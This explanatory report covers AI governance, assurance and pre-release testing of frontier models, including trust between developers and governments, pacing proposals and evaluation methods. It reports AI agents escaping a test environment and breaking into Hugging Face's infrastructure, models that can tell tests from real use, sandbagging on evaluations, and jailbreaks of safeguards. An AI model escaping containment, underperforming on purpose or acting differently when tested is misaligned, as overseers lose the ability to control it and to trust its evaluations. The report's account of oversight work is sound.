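# Building trust in AI governance and security before more capable systems arrive

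## Who has to trust whom, and the main terms

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the category to systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so a model can drop out as better ones appear.

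Few organisations can build such a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars, and notes that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one model can affect every product that runs on it. The hospitals, banks and ministries that depend on these models have few ways to check them, so they rely on what developers, testers and governments tell them. Those groups in turn rely on one another. Many policymakers and security officials want to settle how this reliance should work before much more capable systems appear.

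### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is the quality of deserving that trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the first is an attitude and the second a property, and either can exist without the other. Trust also concerns something specific, in the form "A trusts B to do X." A government might reasonably trust a company to keep hackers out of its computers but doubt that the company would delay a profitable release. The first judgement is about competence and the second about willingness, and trust requires confidence in both. Trusting another party also means accepting some risk of harm if that party fails.

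*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government body, described two ways trust in AI can go wrong. People can misplace their trust in a system that does not deserve it and run risks they may not see, or they can avoid a sound system and lose its benefits. Justified trust is trust in a system that merits it. To build it, someone has to find out whether the system is sound and then explain the findings to people who cannot judge the raw evidence.

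Assurance is that evidence and the work of producing it. It involves three parties: the one responsible for the system, the practitioner who examines it and the user who relies on the conclusion. For a frontier model, these might be the developer, an outside evaluator and a health ministry.

Monitoring lowers the risk of relying on someone, but past some point the person monitoring no longer trusts at all. Some philosophers see no problem with this, because they define trust as a judgement that the risk of relying on someone is low, whatever that party's motives. Others hold that trust is something the other party can betray, and call the rest mere reliance. Most proposals in AI governance aim for trust in the first sense. A regulator who has seen good test results has less need to believe in a company's goodwill, but no regulator sees everything, and the company's motives still matter for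 whatever stays out of view.

### The official bodies

Five government bodies matter most:

- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, whose early work Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) describes.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals-intelligence agency, and also works on defending the government's most sensitive computer systems.
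- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, leads the cyber defence of civilian federal systems in the US and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, tests and researches advanced AI for the British government. Until February 2025 its name was the AI Safety Institute.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

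### What each party knows

The plainest problem between governments and companies is information asymmetry, which means that one party, usually the developer, knows much more than those who must rely on it. A developer knows what data it trained the model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. It also holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with legal disputes, adds to this list design documents, logs of how people use the system, computing power and specialised tooling. An outsider with only the model would still lack most of what is needed to study it properly.

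The gap is widest for systems that a company uses only internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator needs facts about computing power, capabilities and use to show that a company falls under its authority, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large frontier developers to register with a state office. California's equivalent law, SB 53, does not require registration.

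Governments also keep secrets from developers. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model passed the threshold without learning what the threshold is. If the company gives the government early access, it also has to trust officials to guard its trade secrets. The order addresses this concern with terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk.

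Nobody knows some of the things governments want to know about AI systems. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that no one could yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system would avoid particular harmful behaviour. Full disclosure would give governments the same information developers have, but both would still lack these answers.

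A company has access to the evidence about its own systems, but its verdict is hard to believe on its own because it has a stake in the result. Outside evaluators may have no such stake, but they often lack access. According to Brundage and colleagues, when a developer does grant access, it typically does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The evaluator must also trust that the company has shown everything that matters, since a hidden training run can't be detected from the files the company provides.

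Money also complicates the relationship between AI companies and their reviewers. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, wrote in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) that AI companies had in many cases paid their own reviewers and hired away the reviewers' staff. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) suggests judging an evaluator's independence by who controls which systems it examines, which questions it can ask, and whether its findings are made public.

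The company hands over material that a rival would pay for. The evaluator may fear a lawsuit, so many proposals include a safe harbour, which is legal protection for those who test, report or share information in good faith. Evaluators have an advantage over any developer because they have worked with several companies and can compare them.

No AI developer can see how carefully its rivals test their models, or how those rivals would behave with a release date approaching. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may also lose customers to a competitor that does not. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are public policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Rivals can learn only a little from these frameworks, because a careless company can make the same promises as a careful one and spend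 less on keeping them.

An understanding among the leading developers would not cover everyone either. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and Nguyen points out that businesses continue to explore such models, mostly Chinese ones, for consequential decisions, regardless of what the American companies agree to.

The public has to trust all of these parties but sees the least. Users do know how a model behaves in their own office or clinic, which tests often fail to predict. Bengio and colleagues cite research on more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. But users have no routine way to pool what they know.

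Allied states are in a similar position, because American models operate on their territory and can do harm there, but a foreign company and a foreign government hold the evidence. Nguyen complained that the White House had disclosed so little about its voluntary review of models that the companies, Congress, allies and the public were all struggling to judge its rigour. Nguyen's remedy is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a public authority's supervision.

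### From a coffee pot to a frontier model

Writers on AI often use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Product safety has older and tighter definitions. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, uses an electric coffee pot as one of its examples, and this section will use the same example to explain each step of conformity assessment.

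In an evaluation, a laboratory plugs in the pot, measures how hot the casing gets and whether current leaks, and records the results. The report contains these measurements but no formal statement that the pot is safe. To judge them, somebody needs a standard, which is a written, agreed requirement or method for checking a product or organisation. Carnahan and Phelps observe that a good score on a standard that covered only the cord and ignored the heating element would not establish that the pot was electrically safe.

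So far the laboratory has examined only one pot. An audit is an outside party's examination of whether a company's claims and practices meet stated criteria. Here, the auditor might go through the factory's records to see whether the thousandth pot will match the sample. If the results are satisfactory, an outside body issues a certification, a formal statement that the product or organisation meets the standard, and the maker can put a mark on the base. When the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable mainly where the risks are low or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Accreditation is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. Without it, the buyer has no official assurance that the body behind the mark is either.

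In American workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does that last job. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains that the agency recognises private laboratories, audits them regularly and makes them apply for renewal every five years. The laboratories must be completely independent of the manufacturers and of the employers who use the equipment. OSHA does not write the test standards, and it cannot order a manufacturer to seek certification because its authority covers only employers. But employers face penalties for using unapproved equipment, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to get their equipment certified.

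The first link exists for AI. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. CAISI and UK AISI both carry out pre-release testing, in which a government or other outside body evaluates a model before it reaches customers or the public.

Standards for AI are limited. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one that organisations can be certified against, sets requirements for how they manage AI more than for the AI itself. An auditor using it can therefore find sound procedures at a company whose latest model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues want deeper audits, in which auditors have secure access to non-public information and check the company's own safety claims.

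Certification and accreditation are newer still. ISO/IEC 42006, from the international standards organisation ISO (2025), sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies against the management standard. Accreditors can use it as their criteria, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reported that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but that their quality was hard to judge and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

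The comparison with the coffee pot also fails in three ways. Nobody can buy the weights of a closed model and inspect them, as a laboratory can buy a pot and take it apart. Unlike a pot, a model can change after the test because developers keep adjusting it and the software around it, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Finally, some AI models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each.

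### Chronology

The dates up to February 2025 follow Brookings and Bengio and colleagues.

- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The US Commerce Department announces its AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: A second summit takes place in Seoul.
- August 2024: The US institute signs agreements with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.
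- November 2024: The US launches the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.
- February 2025: Paris hosts the third summit. The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- July 2025: ISO/IEC 42006, on bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, comes out.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 September 2026: The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly agree that the industry needs to slow, or "pace", development.

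## Why officials want institutions built early, and the case against

The case for building AI institutions early is that testing bodies, reporting channels and working relationships take years to build while frontier models improve in months, so a government that waits for proof of danger will start too late. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels have defended the premises of this argument since 2023, mostly one at a time. Many opponents accept that the risks are real but doubt that anyone yet knows enough to write good rules, and some distrust the companies now asking for regulation.

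### The timing argument

The case for building institutions early starts from the premise that they take longer to build than AI models. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, urged the Bletchley Park summit to "act fast" (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023). She hoped that within five years, by late 2028, governments would have systems for independent scientific checks, worldwide safety standards and shared security warnings.

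At the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo counted ten members (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo*). A little over a year earlier, no government had a major programme on the science of AI safety. A government can evidently open an institute in about a year, but Raimondo admitted that the science of testing was not yet where it needed to be.

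Scientific research is harder to speed up. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), an account of a panel in New Delhi, includes an example from Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo. Singapore needed extensive research and testing on the turbulence behind the Airbus A380 before officials could decide how far back other aircraft should stay. AI testers face an added difficulty because the models they use to develop their methods may be out of date by the time the methods are ready, whereas the A380 stayed the same during testing.

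The next premise is that developers can see capabilities that governments cannot. Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the country's testing work was "rooted in" its partnerships with the leading companies. Those partnerships let UK AISI learn that people could get around the safeguards on every model it had tested. The partnerships also depend on goodwill, which a minister can't build in the week a dangerous model appears. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, extended the point to buyers, allies and the public.

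Supporters of early institutions also hold that cooperation in a crisis depends on a track record built beforehand. Von der Leyen came close to this argument when she said that air travel became safe because the industry treats reporting an error as responsible behaviour and investigates every one, and that organisations withstand cyberattacks better when they already share warnings. The claim that AI companies and governments must build such habits before an emergency goes further, and the evidence for it is thin. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* describes a case that offers some support to both sides. In June 2026, after reading a threat report from Amazon, the Trump administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and a second model and called the administration's decision a misunderstanding. According to CyberScoop, older models and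 Chinese open-source ones could already do what Amazon had described. An agreed way of checking such reports might have prevented the dispute, although Anthropic's 2024 testing agreement with the Commerce Department did not.

Finally, officials argue that trust speeds adoption. Raimondo said, "Safety breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation." Kyle told the Munich conference that businesses will only use AI they can trust. Nguyen reported in the Council on Foreign Relations article that executives from Wall Street, government and technology wanted assurances that AI was reliable, secure and controllable to satisfy their boards and regulators. This argument is politically useful because it lets officials present a testing body as a service to industry. It is also only partly true, since the businesses exploring Chinese open-weight models are going ahead without such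 assurances.

### Two dilemmas

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early in its life, when they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, and he advised favoring decisions that people can easily reverse if they turn out badly. By that test, releasing a powerful model's weights before understanding its effects is a poor choice, because nobody can recall the copies.

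The *International AI Safety Report* describes a version of this problem called the "evidence dilemma". In the 2026 edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio and colleagues warn that AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If policymakers wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, a risk in addition to Collingridge's concern that the technology itself could become too entrenched to change.

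They do not claim to know how much time remains. The law firm Wiggin quotes their view that between now and 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". A policy suited to only one of these futures is therefore risky.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, propose a way out that they call "radical optionality". They make four assumptions:

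- AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with this much bearing on national security will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to govern it will take years.

From these assumptions, Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they might need. They do not defend the first assumption, and a reader who rejects it has much less reason to want these built quickly. Their proposal follows Collingridge's advice fairly closely, because a legislature can cut the budget of a testing body it turns out not to need.

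### What changed official minds in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and declined to release it to the public. Its internal tests had shown that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first.

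Daniel Lyons (2026) wrote in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, that concern about Mythos appeared to have reversed the White House's position. The administration had championed AI development and criticised European regulation, but by early May some of its officials wanted independent testers to verify a model's safety before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. Executive Order 14409, which established a voluntary review, followed on 2 June.

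Mythos gave officials a concrete case, when before they had mostly had forecasts. It also supported the premise that governments can see little of what new models can do, since Anthropic's own staff had found the capability and Anthropic had decided to withhold the model. A less careful developer might have neither found the capability nor withheld the model.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June that the order did not go far enough. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

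On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), though they also stressed that AI would help defenders. Helen Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, described the warning in stronger terms than the agencies had used, reporting that AI able to "overwhelm the defenses" of governments and businesses was months away.

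CyberScoop pointed out that the agencies cited no secret sources, and that open-source models had been running about six to eight months behind the leading companies. At that pace, a capability that a company withheld in April would be free to download between October and December. The warning is therefore useful evidence of what senior officials believed, but it added little new evidence about the models.

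Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In the worst known case, in July, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At an August event on these failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary company reports were insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting and a government able to respond "before the next major incident".

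On 12 September the developers themselves called for a slowdown. Dario Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that one was needed because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

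Amodei also explained that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from extra time. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not, and neither did the White House. Mythos had moved the administration towards reviewing models, but it was still unwilling to slow their development.

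### Amodei's plan to buy time

At the end of November Amodei turned the call into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Parekh sets out what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed private ones would examine models, with the power to block a release or further internal training.
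- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would stop the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security had not kept up.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to help build its successor. The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. During the wait, researchers would keep using the older model while people study the new one.

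Anthropic adopted a much weaker version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company would wait 14 days and had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the postponement had freed staff for security work and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The same month, METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

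Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and judged that Amodei was now offering to slow to about 85. Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of models would separate today's systems from critically dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or so that Amodei hoped for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because research with the older models continues during each wait.

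The plan still requires institutions to be built first. Somebody has to decide whether a new model is "significantly more capable", check that the developer is keeping it out of research, and license the private testers. A government that passed the law without people able to do these jobs would be relying on the developer's word. Amodei also rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

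### Illustration: a testing body that needs two years

Suppose a government begins building a hypothetical testing body in December 2026 and needs 24 months. The body would be ready at the end of 2028. Forecasts differ on whether that would be before more capable systems arrive.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. By that estimate, the body has about an 80% chance of being ready first.

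The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a year before the body is ready. By this forecast, the body has at most a 35–65% chance of being ready in time, and probably less, because AI could also reach that level during 2028.

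The two forecasts describe different events, so averaging them would make no sense. Erdil's figure concerns a runaway process and its result, while the AI Futures Project's concerns a level of ability, however developers reach it. Neither event is the same as the arrival of the first dangerous model. Mythos was dangerous enough for Anthropic to withhold it long before AI could beat experts at everything.

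We can estimate the risk of waiting if we assume that the yearly risk in each forecast stays constant. Erdil's 20% over two years is then about 10.6% a year, and the AI Futures Project's range is 35% to 65% a year. A government that waits until December 2027 will have its testing body at the end of 2029.

| Forecast | Chance of being in time if work starts in December 2026 | Chance if work starts in December 2027 |
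|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 80% | about 72% |
| AI Futures Project, low end | about 42% | about 27% |
| AI Futures Project, high end | about 12% | about 4% |

Waiting a year loses 8 percentage points under Erdil's forecast and between 8 and 15 under the AI Futures Project's. People who disagree sharply about when powerful AI will arrive can therefore roughly agree on how much a year's delay loses.

Now suppose more capable systems arrive late, in 2040, which is Erdil's median estimate for full automation. A body that was ready at the end of 2028 and cost $100 million a year (another made-up figure) would have spent $1.1 billion by the end of 2039. It would have other models to test in the meantime, but its methods might go stale and its best staff might leave.

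Starting a year early adds only one year's cost. If $100 million raises the chance of being ready by 8 percentage points, the early start pays for itself when being ready is worth more than $1.25 billion, which is far less than the damage Amodei fears. But if an early rule cost the industry $20 billion a year in lost products and investment, being ready would have to be worth $250 billion, about as much as all of that damage. On these numbers, the case for early capacity is much clearer than the case for early restrictions.

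### Rules written too soon

Officials who want early institutions do not always separate testing from regulation. Kyle insisted that British testing was no barrier to entering the market. Raimondo called the American institute "not a regulator", but argued in the same speech that nobody should release an AI system the government could not certify as safe.

Lyons disputes that second idea, arguing that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters interacting with an almost endless range of inputs, and even developers with full access can't predict all its failures. A government certificate would offer "at most a false sense of security", and companies would have to standardise their products to get one. This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against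 testing for a particular dangerous ability, because Anthropic's in-house tests had, by Lyons's own account, revealed what Mythos could do.

A proposal from LawAI aims to avoid acting either too early or too late. A legislature would pass a rule now, but the rule would take effect only once AI could handle most of the work of complying with it. In one example, a rule on exporting risky models would start one month after the Commerce Secretary found an automated system that could tell which models the law covered, was wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction, and cost no more than $10,000 per model. This approach would give supporters of regulation a firm commitment while offering opponents a delay and low costs.

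The proposal includes the caveat that a Commerce Secretary who disliked the rule could never make the finding. The approach also works best for risks that grow with general ability, but a model could become dangerous at hacking well before another could automate compliance. Although AI can fill in forms faster, it would not shorten a 60-day waiting period or reduce the cost of the delay.

### Letting standards grow from practice

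Lyons would rather have developers and courts act first. Companies know their models best and have reputations to protect, and Anthropic held Mythos back without a government order. When harm occurs, lawsuits would show case by case which designs and uses cause injury, and practitioners would turn those lessons into standards. Lyons concedes that this is slower and messier than licensing but expects it to adapt better.

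Aviation partly supports this view, because its safety rules grew out of experience. But that experience was useful only because investigators examined every error and published their findings, as von der Leyen stressed. Without a duty to report, companies can keep their failures private, and their rivals learn nothing from them. Lawsuits also require that someone has already been harmed, so they come too late for a disaster that nobody could compensate. Lyons published in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, when the most prominent example of self-policing was a success.

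### Who gains from the rules

Lyons also warns that established companies can afford pre-release approval far more easily than startups can, and so may welcome it. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

Sceptics already read such warnings as business strategy before the plan appeared. Scientific American reported this view and noted that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell its shares to the public. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press in September described the two companies as seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

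Amodei's plan does exempt companies well behind the frontier. It would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd request from a company that expected a lenient regulator. Avery Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. A company seeking one lenient national rule would instead ask for federal law to override stricter state laws. But the exemption does not help a startup that is catching up with the leaders, which is when the leaders would most want to be rid of the startup. In September Amodei also said that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

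A company can profit from a rule that is also a good idea, so its motive alone isn't enough to judge the rule. It matters more who sets the capability thresholds and who licenses and pays the testers. If those people answer to the leading companies, Sacks will be right about regulatory capture, even if Amodei didn't intend it.

### Competition with China

According to Nguyen's Council on Foreign Relations article, the White House responded to the September call by arguing that slowing down would give China an advantage. The concern is reasonable, since Amodei himself estimates, according to Parekh, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could use up that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Amodei therefore pairs the plan with tighter export controls and talks with Beijing, and the plan depends on both working.

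The objection has much less force against institutions that do not slow developers down. A government can train testers, agree on how to report incidents and secure its own networks while development continues at full speed. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, sees China's progress as a reason to strengthen defenses quickly. He told CyberScoop that China was months or perhaps weeks from matching American capabilities, and that federal agencies and infrastructure operators therefore urgently needed guidance and support to find their own weaknesses. If foreign or open-weight models will soon have the same abilities, restraint by American companies provides only a short delay, and its value depends on how defenders use it.

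### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan would focus on defenders. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience, its capacity to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

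This view challenges the deadline in the timing argument more than the call to build. If hospitals, courts and firms take years to reorganise around AI, then a forecast of when models will beat experts is a poor guide to when society will feel the consequences, and governments may have longer than the illustration above implies. The view also implies that governments should first build resilience across the thousands of organisations that will never train a model, rather than a testing body that watches a handful of developers.

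The Five Eyes agencies gave much the same practical advice, but with far more urgency. In the NSA statement, they told leaders to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can reach critical ones and rehearse for breaches. Leaders can do all of this without predicting which model will be dangerous or trusting its developer. But society's slowness to change protects it only from effects that depend on people adopting AI. An attacker can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted it, and has longer to do so if the hospital takes months to install a security update.

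## How models are tested before release, and what a test can show

Governments that want to prepare defenders need to know what attackers could do with the next model, and pre-release testing is the main way to find out. Evaluators can prove that a model can do something dangerous by watching it do so, but proving that it can't or won't is much harder.

### An evaluation, step by step

The evaluator and the developer first agree on which version of the model the evaluator will get, for how long, on whose computers, and who may publish the results. In Britain this arrangement is voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models.

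The next step is elicitation, or drawing out the model's full ability. A model may fail at a task it could manage with better instructions, software tools or more time. Evaluators therefore try different prompts, connect the model to tools so it can work as an agent, and ask the developer to turn off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. They must also decide how much computing power each attempt can use. UK AISI found that raising the usual cap on computing power changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be progressing.

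The evaluator then runs tasks that represent a particular threat, such as a criminal with little training using the model to break into a company's network. For threats like this, UK AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must retrieve protected data, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the agent must complete many steps in a row.

Experts then attack the safeguards with the filters back on. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to answer a forbidden request, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests. The ability tests show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, while the safeguard tests show how hard it is to make them fail. A developer needs both results, because weak safeguards matter little if the model isn't capable of much harm.

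The evaluator reports its findings to the developer, who can fix the flaws and ask for another test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-release work. The developer still decides whether to release the model. UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

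Finally, the evaluator may publish the results, usually as a summary because a full account could help attackers and expose trade secrets. A score means little unless the summary also gives the model version, the tools and computing power available to the model, and whether its safeguards were on.

### What different levels of access reveal

An evaluator with a customer's access can only send the model prompts and read its responses. Each further level of access lets the evaluator answer questions that can't be answered through the ordinary interface.

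| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | How the product behaves and whether its safeguards withstand outside attackers | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Model without safeguards | Something closer to the model's full ability | Whether the model is holding back, and why it acts as it does |
| Model weights | Activity inside the model, and what a thief could do by retraining it | How the developer trained the model and uses it internally |
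| Employee-level access | Training records, internal-only models and what staff noticed | Whatever the company never recorded or chooses to conceal |

Outside evaluators typically have access only to a model's interface, according to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), a response from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Its example is METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which METR itself described as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Without access to o3's internal reasoning, METR could not have distinguished sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, from a lack of ability.

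The EU may go much further. Its AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models through their interfaces and other technical means, including source code. In March 2026 the Commission drafted rules that define these means. According to Uuk, the Commission could demand the model weights, inspect the infrastructure that hosts the model and get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It could also order the developer to disable any logging that would track the evaluation, because a company that could watch the tests could adapt its model to them.

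Uuk supports these powers and wants the rules to state that evaluators can test a model both with and without its safeguards. Uuk also wants longer evaluations for more complex models. But deeper access also creates risks. Every copy of the weights outside the company is another target for thieves. And if a developer can't log a test, only the evaluator can notice when it goes wrong. In July 2026, UK AISI took days to notice that a test had gone wrong.

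### UK AISI's results

UK AISI's cyber tests show how quickly models have improved. In April 2025, no model could complete any of the institute's expert capture-the-flag tasks, which are meant for human professionals. About a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to the newsletter article *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human professional about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to finish one of the institute's multi-step simulations.

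UK AISI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. In July 2026 it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so withholding a closed model now gives defenders less time to prepare.

Safeguards have improved as well. UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the time its experts needed to defeat them had risen from minutes to hours. A few hours would deter a casual user but probably not a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. The figure also measures only the time needed to find a jailbreak, which anyone who learns of it can reuse in seconds. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems,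 so the number of hours a human expert needs may soon be less informative.

### Getting the same result twice

A result is more convincing if another laboratory can repeat it. The international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has run joint tests partly to see whether its members can repeat each other's results.

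In a pilot in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in different languages. The US Commerce Department reported that small differences in method, and the techniques testers used to make the model run efficiently, could affect the results. Two competent institutes could therefore test the same model and publish different scores.

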